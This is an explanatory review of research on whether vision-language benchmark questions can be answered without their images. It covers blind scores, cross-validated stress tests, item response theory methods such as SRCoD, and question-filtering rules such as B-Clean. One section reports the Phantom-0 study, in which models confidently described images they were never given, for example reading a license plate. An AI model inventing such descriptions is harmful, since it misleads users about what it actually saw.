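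Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, audited many more benchmarks with smaller models. They gave five inexpensive models from different companies 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, without the images, and sampled eight answers per item. The highest average score was 66.7%, on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, which fits the earlier point about textbook diagrams. The average on MMMU was 51.2%. If every question had four options, correcting for chance would reduce these averages to about 56% and 35%.

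The same audit found that, without images, the five models averaged above 50% on about two-fifths of all the items (the cutoff was 80% for yes-or-no questions). That share would probably be higher for the strongest models.

Fu and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with and without images and found that the drop in score varied widely between benchmarks. On MMMU, the average fell only from 46.5% to 42.7% without images, and the three InternVL3.5 models scored higher without them, though not all by a clear margin. On InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, the average fell from 66.0% to 16.9%. Infographics usually present specific figures that a model is unlikely to know, so this result is encouraging for people who write questions about charts.

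They also replaced each image with a short caption written by another model. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the caption worked at least as well as the image. The caption contains information from the picture, so this doesn't mean the questions can be answered blind. It does mean that a benchmark can have a large visual gain even if its questions need no more from the images than a short description can hold.

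Ratios can mislead when scores are low. The eight models averaged 5.5% on RealWorldQA with images and 6.1% without them, for a mirage score of about 111%. Both averages are so low that this ratio is poor evidence of a shortcut. Reporting both scores alongside any ratio avoids the problem.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful contrast because its blind score is so low. It has 522 free-form questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, so its mirage score was about 12%. The model made three attempts at each question. Without the media, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once but only four every time, which suggests that most of its successes were lucky guesses. The examples that Guo and colleagues reprint mostly have two possible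 answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it.

The 6.6% may still underestimate what the text gives away. Guo and colleagues describe the prompt as unchanged, but they also list a special system prompt for the blind test that tells the model not to guess if it lacks information. The model clearly guessed on some questions anyway. If told to answer every question, it would probably have been right more often, although free-form questions limit how much guessing can help.

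This comparison also shows a weakness in the visual reliance ratio, which depends on the model's skill as well as on how much the benchmark relies on images. GPT-6 Astra's ratio on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is 50%, lower than GPT-5.1's 54% on MMMU-Pro, even though MMMU-Pro's questions are far easier to answer blind. GPT-6 Astra's ratio is low because it gets many questions wrong even with the picture. The blind score and a chance-corrected mirage score are therefore better for comparing benchmarks.

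Blind scores for other models from late 2026 are scarce. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) covers ten domains and five models available through an API. At least one of the five models was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions, and the visual gain ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across domains. The 46.1% is higher than a typical model's blind score because only one of the five had to be right. On four-option questions, at least one of five independent random guessers would be right 76% of the time. The range of gains is more informative, because it shows that an overall average can hide domains where the images hardly matter.

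GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro* leaderboard with 89%, but that score doesn't measure how much the images contributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra has learned more facts than GPT-5.1, it may well score higher without the images too.

### Missing images and instructions to guess

Asadi and colleagues tested how models respond to questions about images they were never given. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories with no images, and measured the mirage rate, the percentage of answers that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. The models they tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average.

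Some answers were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Gemini-2.5-Pro described a circuit diagram as an audio amplifier and named the chip at its center. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate is easy to confuse with the mirage score. Phantom-0's questions have no correct answers because their pictures don't exist, so the mirage rate measures only whether models notice that a picture is missing, not whether a benchmark has shortcuts. A high rate means that evaluators can't count on a model to report a missing image, and that a model's description of a picture is poor evidence that it used one.

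The prompt has a large effect on mirage rates. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat applications reported that the image was missing more often than the same models did through an API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference.

Prompts also affect blind scores. Many benchmark designers look for shortcuts by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently removing the image, using GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. In the guessing condition, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's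 30 subjects, guessing did in five, and the two conditions tied in two. If each condition were equally likely to score higher, and the subjects were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in a thousand times.

Asadi and colleagues think the model works differently when it answers as if an image were present. They suggest that it makes up a plausible picture and, in doing so, draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The extra instruction also asked for a reason, and an unusual prompt might lower a score just because it differs from the prompts the model was trained on. The comparison also covers only one model.

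A designer who tests questions only by removing the image and telling the model to guess may keep some that the model would have answered correctly if the image had been removed without comment. A normal benchmark run doesn't tell the model to guess, so removing the image without comment is closer to the conditions in which answering without it would raise a score. Running both versions and flagging any question the model solves in either would catch more of these questions, but it would also flag more lucky guesses.

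As with the medical questions that clinicians had checked, people can't replace the model in this test. Selch and colleagues asked eight researchers to choose the correct description of an inconsistency in a paper without seeing the relevant figures or text. The researchers scored 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.1% on the same questions, also without the figures or text.

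### What a correct blind answer proves

The main objection to all of these measures is that a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a model answers "July" to the ice cream question with no chart. Given the chart, it might find the tallest bar and read the label below it, or ignore the chart and rely on an association between ice cream and summer learned in training, and it would answer "July" either way. Asadi and colleagues accept this point and do not claim that models never use images.

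*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image and labels some of the responses with the image as "mirage-like". It treats this label as a proxy because the output alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the picture. It then tests whether the model's internal representations predict the label. Even if they do, the label is still a proxy based on comparing responses.

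The total scores leave a second uncertainty, because visual gain is a net figure. It is the percentage of items the model gets right only with the image, minus the percentage it gets right only without it. If we take GPT-5.1's two MMMU-Pro scores as comparable, the image could have turned a wrong answer into a right one on anywhere from 28.1% to 52.1% of the items. At the upper end, it would also have turned a right answer into a wrong one on 24% of them. Publishing the results for each item would show where in this range the figure falls, apart from the effect of luck in single attempts.

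The blind test can still set a minimum for how much the pictures matter. At least 47 of GPT-6 Astra's 53.6 points on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, or about 88% of its correct answers, came from questions it failed without the media. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, the minimum is about 37% of its correct answers. Part of that minimum could come from refusals, since a model that declines to answer without an image might start guessing when it gets one. Testing the model with an unrelated image helps check for this. If the score rises almost as much with the wrong picture as with the right one, the model isn't gaining much from the picture's content.

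Testing a model without the picture supports claims about the benchmark better than claims about the model. If a model reliably answers an item without its chart, that item can't distinguish a model that reads charts from one that doesn't, whatever either model does when the chart is there. A developer who wants to show that a model reads charts well needs other items.

Blind scores can also help explain why one model beats another. With images, Gemini-3-Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro, but without them it scored five points lower. Better guessing from the text therefore can't explain its lead, unless Gemini-3-Pro refused to answer more often in the blind run. In contrast, the blind score of the fine-tuned video model in the previous section rose almost as much as its score with the video.

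## Fitting statistical models to the test set to find hidden shortcuts

Before fine-tuning, that video model's blind score would have made VSI-Bench look almost free of text-only shortcuts. Training on similar questions then raised the score sharply, although the test hadn't changed. A blind test misses patterns that a model could learn but hasn't yet, such as "2" being the usual answer to VSI-Bench counting questions.

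These patterns matter because later models may train on data from the same source, or on the benchmark itself. Brown and colleagues recommend that designers look for them by fitting a text-only model to the test set before releasing it. They recommend using the test set because most benchmarks for current VLMs don't have a training set, and a separate set of questions made in the same way could miss accidental patterns in the particular test questions. In CV-Bench, for example, books are nearly always the closer object.

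### The Test-set Stress-Test

A model that has trained on a question might simply remember the answer, so testing it on the same question would reveal little. The Test-set Stress-Test avoids this with five-fold cross-validation, a standard statistical technique:

1. Split the questions at random into five equal groups, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
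3. Test the model on the fifth fold and record a score for each question.
4. Return to the original model and repeat with a different fold held out, until each fold has served once as the test.

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, so each round uses 4,104 for training and 1,026 for testing. After the last round, every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. If that score is high, the model either could already answer the question, learned something from the other questions that applies to this one, or scored well by chance.

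Brown and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which reduces compute by training only a small number of added weights. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench and 14 for MMMU on a single data-center GPU.

A multiple-choice question's score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and a numerical question's score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct number. Brown and colleagues call this the bias score of question x, or s(x). The benchmark's stress-test score is the average of s(x) over all questions.

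A high s(x) doesn't distinguish knowledge that the model already had from patterns that it learned in the other folds. To separate them, Brown and colleagues also score the original model without any fine-tuning (its zero-shot score) and subtract:

Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

Here s₀(x) is the zero-shot score of question x. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 when asked which month had the highest ice cream sales, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.75. Then s(x) is 0.75 but Δs(x) is only 0.05, because the model could already answer from general knowledge. If the score for another question about the kiosk rises from 0.25 to 0.75, s(x) is the same but Δs(x) is 0.50, and the designer should look for a pattern in the benchmark's answers. Ranking questions by s(x) finds both kinds of shortcut, while ranking by Δs(x) finds those from the test set.

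### Results on five benchmarks

The table gives Qwen2-7B's average score before and after fine-tuning. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns shown. GPT-4o's blind accuracy is included for context, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts correct choices instead of averaging probabilities.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Stress-test score | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
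|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The best evidence that the stress test adds to what a blind test shows comes from comparing MMStar with the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. In a blind test, the original Qwen2-7B scores almost the same on both, with 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench. Fine-tuning then adds 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer and reviewed the rest by hand.

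The largest gains are on the two benchmarks that rely on templates. On VSI-Bench as a whole, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, and repeated runs gave nearly the same result. The CV-Bench gain is less certain. The original model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from the model learning the answer format. The gain also varied from about 13 to 18 points across repetitions of the procedure.

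GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the same MMMU multiple-choice questions without their images, so the near-zero gain doesn't mean that the questions need them. GPT-4o probably relies mostly on knowledge of the subjects, which a model doesn't learn from the other questions. For example, a question about an engineering drawing is little help in answering one about a painting.

The gain on MMMU may also be an underestimate. The test used 847 questions, so the model had fewer than 700 to learn from in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. When Brown and colleagues counted correct choices instead of averaging probabilities, the gain was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. They treat any small gain as a lower bound because a stronger model might find more.

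### Finding out which pattern the model used

A fine-tuned language model gives the designer a score but little indication of what it learned. Brown and colleagues therefore offer a second version for benchmarks built from templates. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The designer first describes each question with a list of features, such as the object it is about and that object's average size in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and the designer can check which features contributed most to its predictions.

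On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on the most frequent answers. One feature, the typical size of that kind of object, accounted for about 97% of the feature importance. The designer can fix this by dropping objects that barely vary in size or choosing more varied examples of them. The forest has no zero-shot score to subtract, and someone has to write new features for each benchmark.

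The features can also leak the answer. Brown and colleagues had to exclude a feature that measured how often the correct answer for a pair of objects had been correct in the training folds, because calculating it for a held-out question requires knowing that question's answer. They check for such leaks by scrambling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of that fold's features change.

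Benchmarks about figures often have several questions per figure, which creates another kind of leak. If a training question asks, "How much ice cream did the kiosk sell in July, its busiest month?", a model may learn the answer to a held-out question about which month was busiest. Keeping all the questions about one figure in the same fold prevents this. When Brown and colleagues grouped VSI-Bench's questions by scene, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. Most of the patterns the language model learned therefore hold across scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for both random and grouped folds.

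The scores of individual questions are much less reliable than the benchmark's total. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. In another comparison, the language model's list of 200 questions to remove shared 68 with the forest's list of 1,000. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 39. The lists may differ partly because the language model's used Δs(x) and the forest's used s(x). Still, a designer who plans to delete questions, as in Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning, should read the flagged ones first.

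### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, has a public training set, so Asadi and colleagues didn't need folds to train the text-only model that outscored leading VLMs and radiologists. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that GPT-4o, which didn't see the X-rays, wrote the roughly 696,000 four-option questions from radiologists' reports. Automatic checks covered format and medical content, and radiologists reviewed samples. One of the checks was meant to ensure that questions required interpretation instead of recall, which is different from testing whether a model can answer without the X-ray.

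Asadi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model released about nine months before ReXVQA and so unlikely to have trained on it. They used a single desktop machine to fine-tune the model on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed, then tested it on the public test set and a private one. Keeping test questions secret evidently offers little protection when the public training questions come from the same process.

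Asadi and colleagues don't identify the patterns the model learned. More than a third of ReXVQA's questions are about findings absent from the X-ray. Radiologists tend to mention the same absent findings, such as a collapsed lung, in report after report, so those findings may often be the correct answer. GPT-4o invented the distractors, and it may have worded them differently from the findings it took from a report. A random forest with features for the finding and the wording could test both guesses.

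The comparison with doctors is weaker than it sounds. In Pal and colleagues' study, three radiology residents, who are doctors in training, read 200 sampled cases. The best scored 77.27%, with a margin of error of about six points. If Asadi and colleagues used those scores, they compared a model's result on a large test set with three residents' results on a small sample. Unlike the model, the residents also hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers beforehand.

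A high ReXVQA score is still poor evidence that a model reads X-rays, especially if the developer trained it on the public questions. But the text-only model's result doesn't show that other high-scoring models used the same patterns. MedGemma, a medical VLM, scored 83.24% in Pal and colleagues' evaluation, and much of that may have come from reading the images. MedGemma's own score without the images would be a better test of this than the score of a different model trained to answer from text alone. The text-only model's score also combines patterns in ReXVQA with medical knowledge the model already had, and the zero-shot subtraction would separate the two.

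The stress test has a similar limit. Its model trains on correct answers from the test set, which an ordinary model shouldn't have seen, so its score of 42.7 on VSI-Bench doesn't predict any ordinary model's blind score. But 42.7 is close to the 44.7 that the video model reached after training on similar questions about other rooms. The comparison is reasonable because both models use a Qwen2 language model, though the scoring differs slightly. On VSI-Bench, at least, the stress test seems to have given a realistic idea of what training on similar data can do.

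### Estimating what each item needs

The stress test estimates how predictable an answer is from the text. It doesn't distinguish an item that needs both the image and the question from one that needs only the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for making this distinction, called SRCoD (Structure-Response Co-calibrated Diagnosis). SRCoD fits a statistical model to VLMs' answers instead of to the text of the questions.

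Fourteen VLMs answer every multiple-choice item under four conditions: with the image, question, and options; with the image and options; with the question and options; and with the options alone. The prompts tell the models which inputs are missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower with similar wording than when the image was removed without notice, so SRCoD may underestimate how many items can be answered from the text.

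The simplest analysis would compare the percentage of correct answers in each condition. Those percentages depend heavily on which models took part, though. Exam designers have the same problem when different groups of students take a test, and they deal with it using item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version is:

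P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

SRCoD's predecessor, M3IRT, splits ability and difficulty into four parts, for the image, the text, the combination of the two, and a base that applies in every condition. It comes from Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*. SRCoD keeps these four parts, and its central formula is:

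P_ijc = σ(φ(c)ᵀ(a_j ⊙ θ_i − b_j))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_ijc | The probability that model i answers item j correctly under condition c |
| c = (c_v, c_t) | The condition: c_v is 1 if the image is present and 0 if not, and c_t does the same for the question text |
| φ(c) = (1, c_v, c_t, c_v·c_t) | Four switches, for the base, image, text and combined parts |
| θ_i | The four abilities of model i |
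| a_j and b_j | The four discriminations and four difficulties of item j |
| ⊙ | Multiplies the matching entries of two lists |
| ᵀ | Multiplies the result by the switches and adds it up |

The formula computes a number for each part, adds those whose switches are on, and converts the sum into a probability. It includes the combined part only when both the image and the question are present.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights the state. The options are Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne. Suppose that for a typical model the base part comes to −1.1, the image part to 3.0, the text part to 3.5 and the combined part to −2.5. (These numbers are invented.)

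| Input | Sum | Probability of answering "Cheyenne" |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | −1.1 | 25% |
| Image and options | −1.1 + 3.0 = 1.9 | 87% |
| Question and options | −1.1 + 3.5 = 2.4 | 92% |
| Everything | −1.1 + 3.0 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 2.9 | 95% |

The combined part is negative because a model that already has the question gains little from the map. SRCoD turns the four probabilities into a score for each of four types and assigns the item to the type with the highest score:

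| Type | What is enough to answer | How SRCoD calculates the score | Wyoming item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Either the image or the question | The lower of the image and question probabilities, minus options only | 0.62 |
| Visual | The image | Image, minus the higher of question and options only | −0.05 |
| Textual | The question | Question, minus the higher of image and options only | 0.05 |
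| Synergistic | Only the image and question together | Everything, minus the higher of image and question | 0.03 |

With these numbers, the Wyoming item is redundant, and SRCoD classified the real item the same way. The question names the state, and someone who saw only the map and a list of state capitals could guess the question. An item that asks for the color of a sidewalk is textual, because gray is a safe guess. An item that asks which numbered point on a graph of a nerve impulse is the resting potential is synergistic, because the question doesn't show where the points are and the graph doesn't indicate which one to choose. Redundant and textual items are a problem for a designer who wants items to need their images.

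SRCoD also converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. For the invented numbers, the redundant share is 38% and the others are each about 20%. These shares are easy to misread, because the redundant share would be only about 48% even if models always failed with the options alone and always succeeded in the other three conditions.

Model answers can be misleading when the models lack a skill. If most of the 14 models read graphs badly, they will fail the nerve-impulse item even with the graph, and it will seem to contribute little. SRCoD therefore adds a prior, an initial estimate based on the content of the item and its correct answer. The prior comes from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that the image and text give about the answer into four amounts:

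- R, the information that both of them provide
- U_v, the information that only the image provides
- U_t, the information that only the text provides
- S, the information that appears only when they are combined

The image alone provides R + U_v, the text alone provides R + U_t, and the two together provide R + U_v + U_t + S. An existing estimator approximates these amounts for each item, and SRCoD converts them into a prior probability for each of the four types. It then fits the formula to the models' answers, with a penalty for results that differ from the prior. The penalty is weaker when the prior is spread more evenly across the types, and the models' answers can still outweigh the prior.

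### Checking the estimates against people

Uebayashi and colleagues tested M3IRT mainly by adding defective items to three benchmarks until they made up half of each. They made these items by swapping images or text between questions. When M3IRT selected half of the enlarged MMMU set, only 24% of the selected items were defective. This shows that the method can avoid badly mismatched items, but ordinary shortcuts are harder to notice than a question with the wrong picture.

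They also compared M3IRT's estimates with crowd workers' answers to 200 questions from each benchmark. They checked whether people gained most from having both image and text on the questions that M3IRT rated as most dependent on combining the two. The correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench (general questions about images), 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista (visual mathematics questions). The MMMU and MathVista results are not very informative, because the workers answered only 41% and 23% of those questions correctly even with both image and text.

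Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only items that people could solve. Three people answered each candidate item in full, and it stayed in the pool if at least two answered correctly. From that pool they took 1,000 items each from ScienceQA (school science questions), MMMU and SEED-Bench. Five people then answered each item with the image and options, and five answered it with the question and options. They counted an input as enough if at least three of the five answered correctly, and the two results together determined the human label. The table shows how often each method chose the same type as people did.

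| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Information decomposition alone | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Comparing percentages correct | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD did better than the other methods on all three benchmarks, and its average lead over M3IRT is too large to be sampling error. Its results still differed from people's judgments on nearly two items in five. On MMMU, simply comparing the percentages did better than M3IRT and came within five points of SRCoD.

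Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. If five people guess at random on a question with four options, at least three of them will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in some ScienceQA items, this happens half the time, so an input can look sufficient by chance. The labels also depend on what the annotators knew. A model may be able to answer from the text when most people can't, and then SRCoD's estimate could be more useful to a designer than the human label.

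Zhang and colleagues also tested SRCoD without relying on human labels. They fitted it without any Qwen models, then checked how those models did on the items it had classified as synergistic. The Qwen models scored 11 points higher on ScienceQA and 15 points higher on SEED-Bench with both inputs than with the better single input. Leaving out the Ministral models instead gave similar results. The categories therefore have some predictive value, at least on average, for models that weren't used in the fitting.

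SRCoD can misjudge questions when models read their figures or tables poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that models' poor understanding of molecular diagrams can make items look more synergistic than they are, and that trouble reading contingency tables can hide what the image contributes. Most of their 14 models were small open-weight ones or older commercial ones, so stronger models might reduce these errors. SRCoD also uses models that haven't been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so it can miss patterns those models haven't learned, which the stress test is meant to find.

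### Items that don't need the question

SRCoD's visual type corresponds to a shortcut that blind tests can't detect. Suppose the kiosk chart is titled "Ice cream sales" and a question asks what the kiosk sold, with the options ice cream, umbrellas, newspapers and sandcastle buckets. A model could choose the only option that matches the chart without seeing the question. This item requires its image, but it tests whether the model can match a word to a picture rather than whether it can find what the question asks for.

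In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in 23 benchmarks by replacing each question with one from another item and keeping the original image. For a random baseline, they replaced both. On MMBench, a general benchmark of visual abilities, three VLMs voting together scored 41 points above that baseline when given the original image but the wrong question.

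They found the same kind of shortcut in MMStar and MMMU-Pro, two benchmarks whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, and in ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. On ChartQA, the models also beat the baseline by about 12 points when given the right question with the wrong chart. Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both inputs, and none of those four were about documents or charts. Even in one of these four, the text alone was often enough to answer questions about relative location.

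Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers concentrated on stopping models from answering with the text alone, and accidentally let them answer with the image alone. This is plausible, because a distractor that fits the question well may still be absent from the picture. But their experiment doesn't establish the cause, because it didn't compare earlier and later versions of each benchmark with everything else held constant. The three VLMs also date from 2024, although a model from late 2025 showed similar shortcuts on the benchmarks where they tested it.

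More recent evidence comes from PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language that Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues wrote by hand for *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026). A multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the model chooses it in every rotation of the options, so random guessing scores 0.38%. The table shows results for two of the models on the multiple-choice questions.

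| Model | Everything | Question removed | Image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% |

Removing the question lowered Qwen3.5's score by only 10 points, while removing the image lowered it by 37. A designer who ran only a blind test would see how much the images matter but could easily miss that the questions often matter little.

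Kołos and colleagues had tried to prevent this while writing the benchmark. They gave 11 models the image and options without the question and reviewed any item that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. They then wrote more plausible distractors, added options or made the question open-ended. Many items evidently still had the shortcut. The shortcut did not affect the open-ended questions, on which every model they tested without the question scored zero.

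## Removing the questions that text-only models solve

The simplest way to deal with an item that a model answers without its image is to delete it. Designers must then choose which models attempt the items, how many tries they get, how many correct answers lead to removal, and whether a person reviews the result. A model can also guess correctly on an item that does need its image, so a strict rule deletes many good items, while a lenient one keeps many that models can answer without the image.

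### How designers decide what to remove

When Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) revised *MMBench* in 2024, they asked several language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, to answer each question from its text alone. If more than half were right, a person checked the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. This check protects good questions that the models got right by luck. But people often can't see how a model could answer without the image, as with the medical questions that clinicians had approved, so a reviewer may keep a question that has a real shortcut. Liu and colleagues also had a person check for errors in any question that every VLM they tried got wrong with the image.

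*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes how MMStar's designers selected its questions from 22,401 in six older benchmarks. Eight language models tried every question without the image, and the designers kept those that at most two models answered correctly. This left 11,607 questions, from which three experts chose 1,500 that depended on the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty.

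In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) also gave the text-only model a detailed caption of the image with each candidate question. Another model wrote the caption after seeing the image and the question, without answering the question. The text-only model then tried each question five times, and Yan and colleagues removed any it answered correctly at least three times. They rechecked the remaining questions by hand. They rewrote most of the multiple-choice questions in the final set of 1,200 to need a free-form answer.

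The caption makes this filter much stricter than a blind test. A good caption for the kiosk chart would give the sales for each month, so the second model could find the month with sales of about 400 tubs, September. The filter would then delete the question, even though the first model had to read the chart to write the caption. This is a serious drawback for charts and tables, since words and numbers can convey most of their content. The method works better for questions whose images are hard to describe, such as a tangle of crossing lines. It also tends to keep questions whose images the first model describes badly, because a wrong caption makes the second model less likely to answer correctly.

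Yuan and colleagues also used their audit as the first filter for their own benchmark, MMGist. They removed the 9,465 items on which the five models' average blind score was above the cutoff.

Asadi and colleagues proposed the strictest rule in a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image.

| Filter | Models and tries | What they receive | Remove the item if | Human review |
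|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Several language models | Text of the item | More than half are right | Before removal |
| MMStar | Eight language models | Text of the item | Three or more are right | To choose the final set |
| See2Think | One model, five tries | Question and caption | Three or more tries are right | Of the retained items |
| MMGist | Five models, eight tries each | Text of the item | The average is above 50% | Later, for defects |
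| B-Clean | The models under comparison | Text of the item | Any model is right | None |

### How many good items luck removes

Suppose a question depends entirely on its image, so a model without the image can only guess. If the question has k options and n models guess independently, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For three models and five options, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. A designer who removes every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image would therefore delete almost half of the questions that depend entirely on their images.

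The next table gives the percentage of perfectly visual items that each rule would remove if all guesses were random and independent.

| Rule | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three models is right (B-Clean) | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| At least three of eight models are right (MMStar) | 32.1% | 20.3% |
| At least three of five tries are right (See2Think) | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| The average over 40 tries is above 50% (MMGist) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

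Rules that remove fewer good items also miss more shortcuts. If the wording eliminates two of four options, a model answering blind has a 50% chance of being right. Three such models would trigger the B-Clean rule 87.5% of the time, but 40 independent tries would average above 50% only about 44% of the time. The MMGist rule would also usually keep an item that one of the five models had memorized, because the average would be around 40% if the other four guessed at random.

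Real guesses aren't independent, and whether this raises or lowers the number of items lost depends on the rule. If three models always chose the same option, a rule that removes an item when any model answers correctly would remove 20% of five-option items instead of 48.8%, because three identical guesses are no more likely to include the right answer than one. Under a majority rule, correlation increases the loss. If a model gave the same answer on all five tries, a three-out-of-five rule would remove 25% of four-option items instead of 10.4%. Repeated tries by one model are likely to be strongly correlated, so the low figures in the table for See2Think and MMGist are optimistic. In the extreme case where each of MMGist's five models gave the same answer on all eight tries, the 40 tries would amount to five, and the loss with four options would be 10.4%.

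Removing every question that at least one model answers correctly works worst for yes-or-no questions. If five models guessed independently, this filter would delete 96.9% of them, whether or not they had shortcuts. Even if the five models always gave the same answer, it would delete half of the questions that can't be answered without the figure or table. Luck matters much less for open-ended questions, where a random guess is seldom right.

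CircularEval, a scoring method from MMBench, could reduce the number of questions removed because a text-only model got them right by luck. It gives a model credit only if the model answers correctly in every rotation of the options, a rule the Polish benchmark PoVisLE also uses. A filter that applied this rule would rarely remove a question because of random guessing or a preference for the letter B. It wouldn't help if a model preferred the content of one option, since the model would choose that option wherever it appeared.

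### What B-Clean did to three benchmarks

B-Clean has four steps:

1. Run each model under comparison on the whole benchmark without the images.
2. Remove every item that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed items, and remove any remaining test items that it answers correctly.
4. Run the models under comparison on the remaining items with the images.

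Asadi and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without the optional step, which resembles the stress test in the previous section. Each cell below gives a model's score with images, before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Items kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
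| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as evidence that answers given without the image had partly inflated the original rankings. The evidence is weak, because the new order depends on about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1 also lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is a bigger change, but the original scores there may come from a harder version of the test, as discussed earlier.

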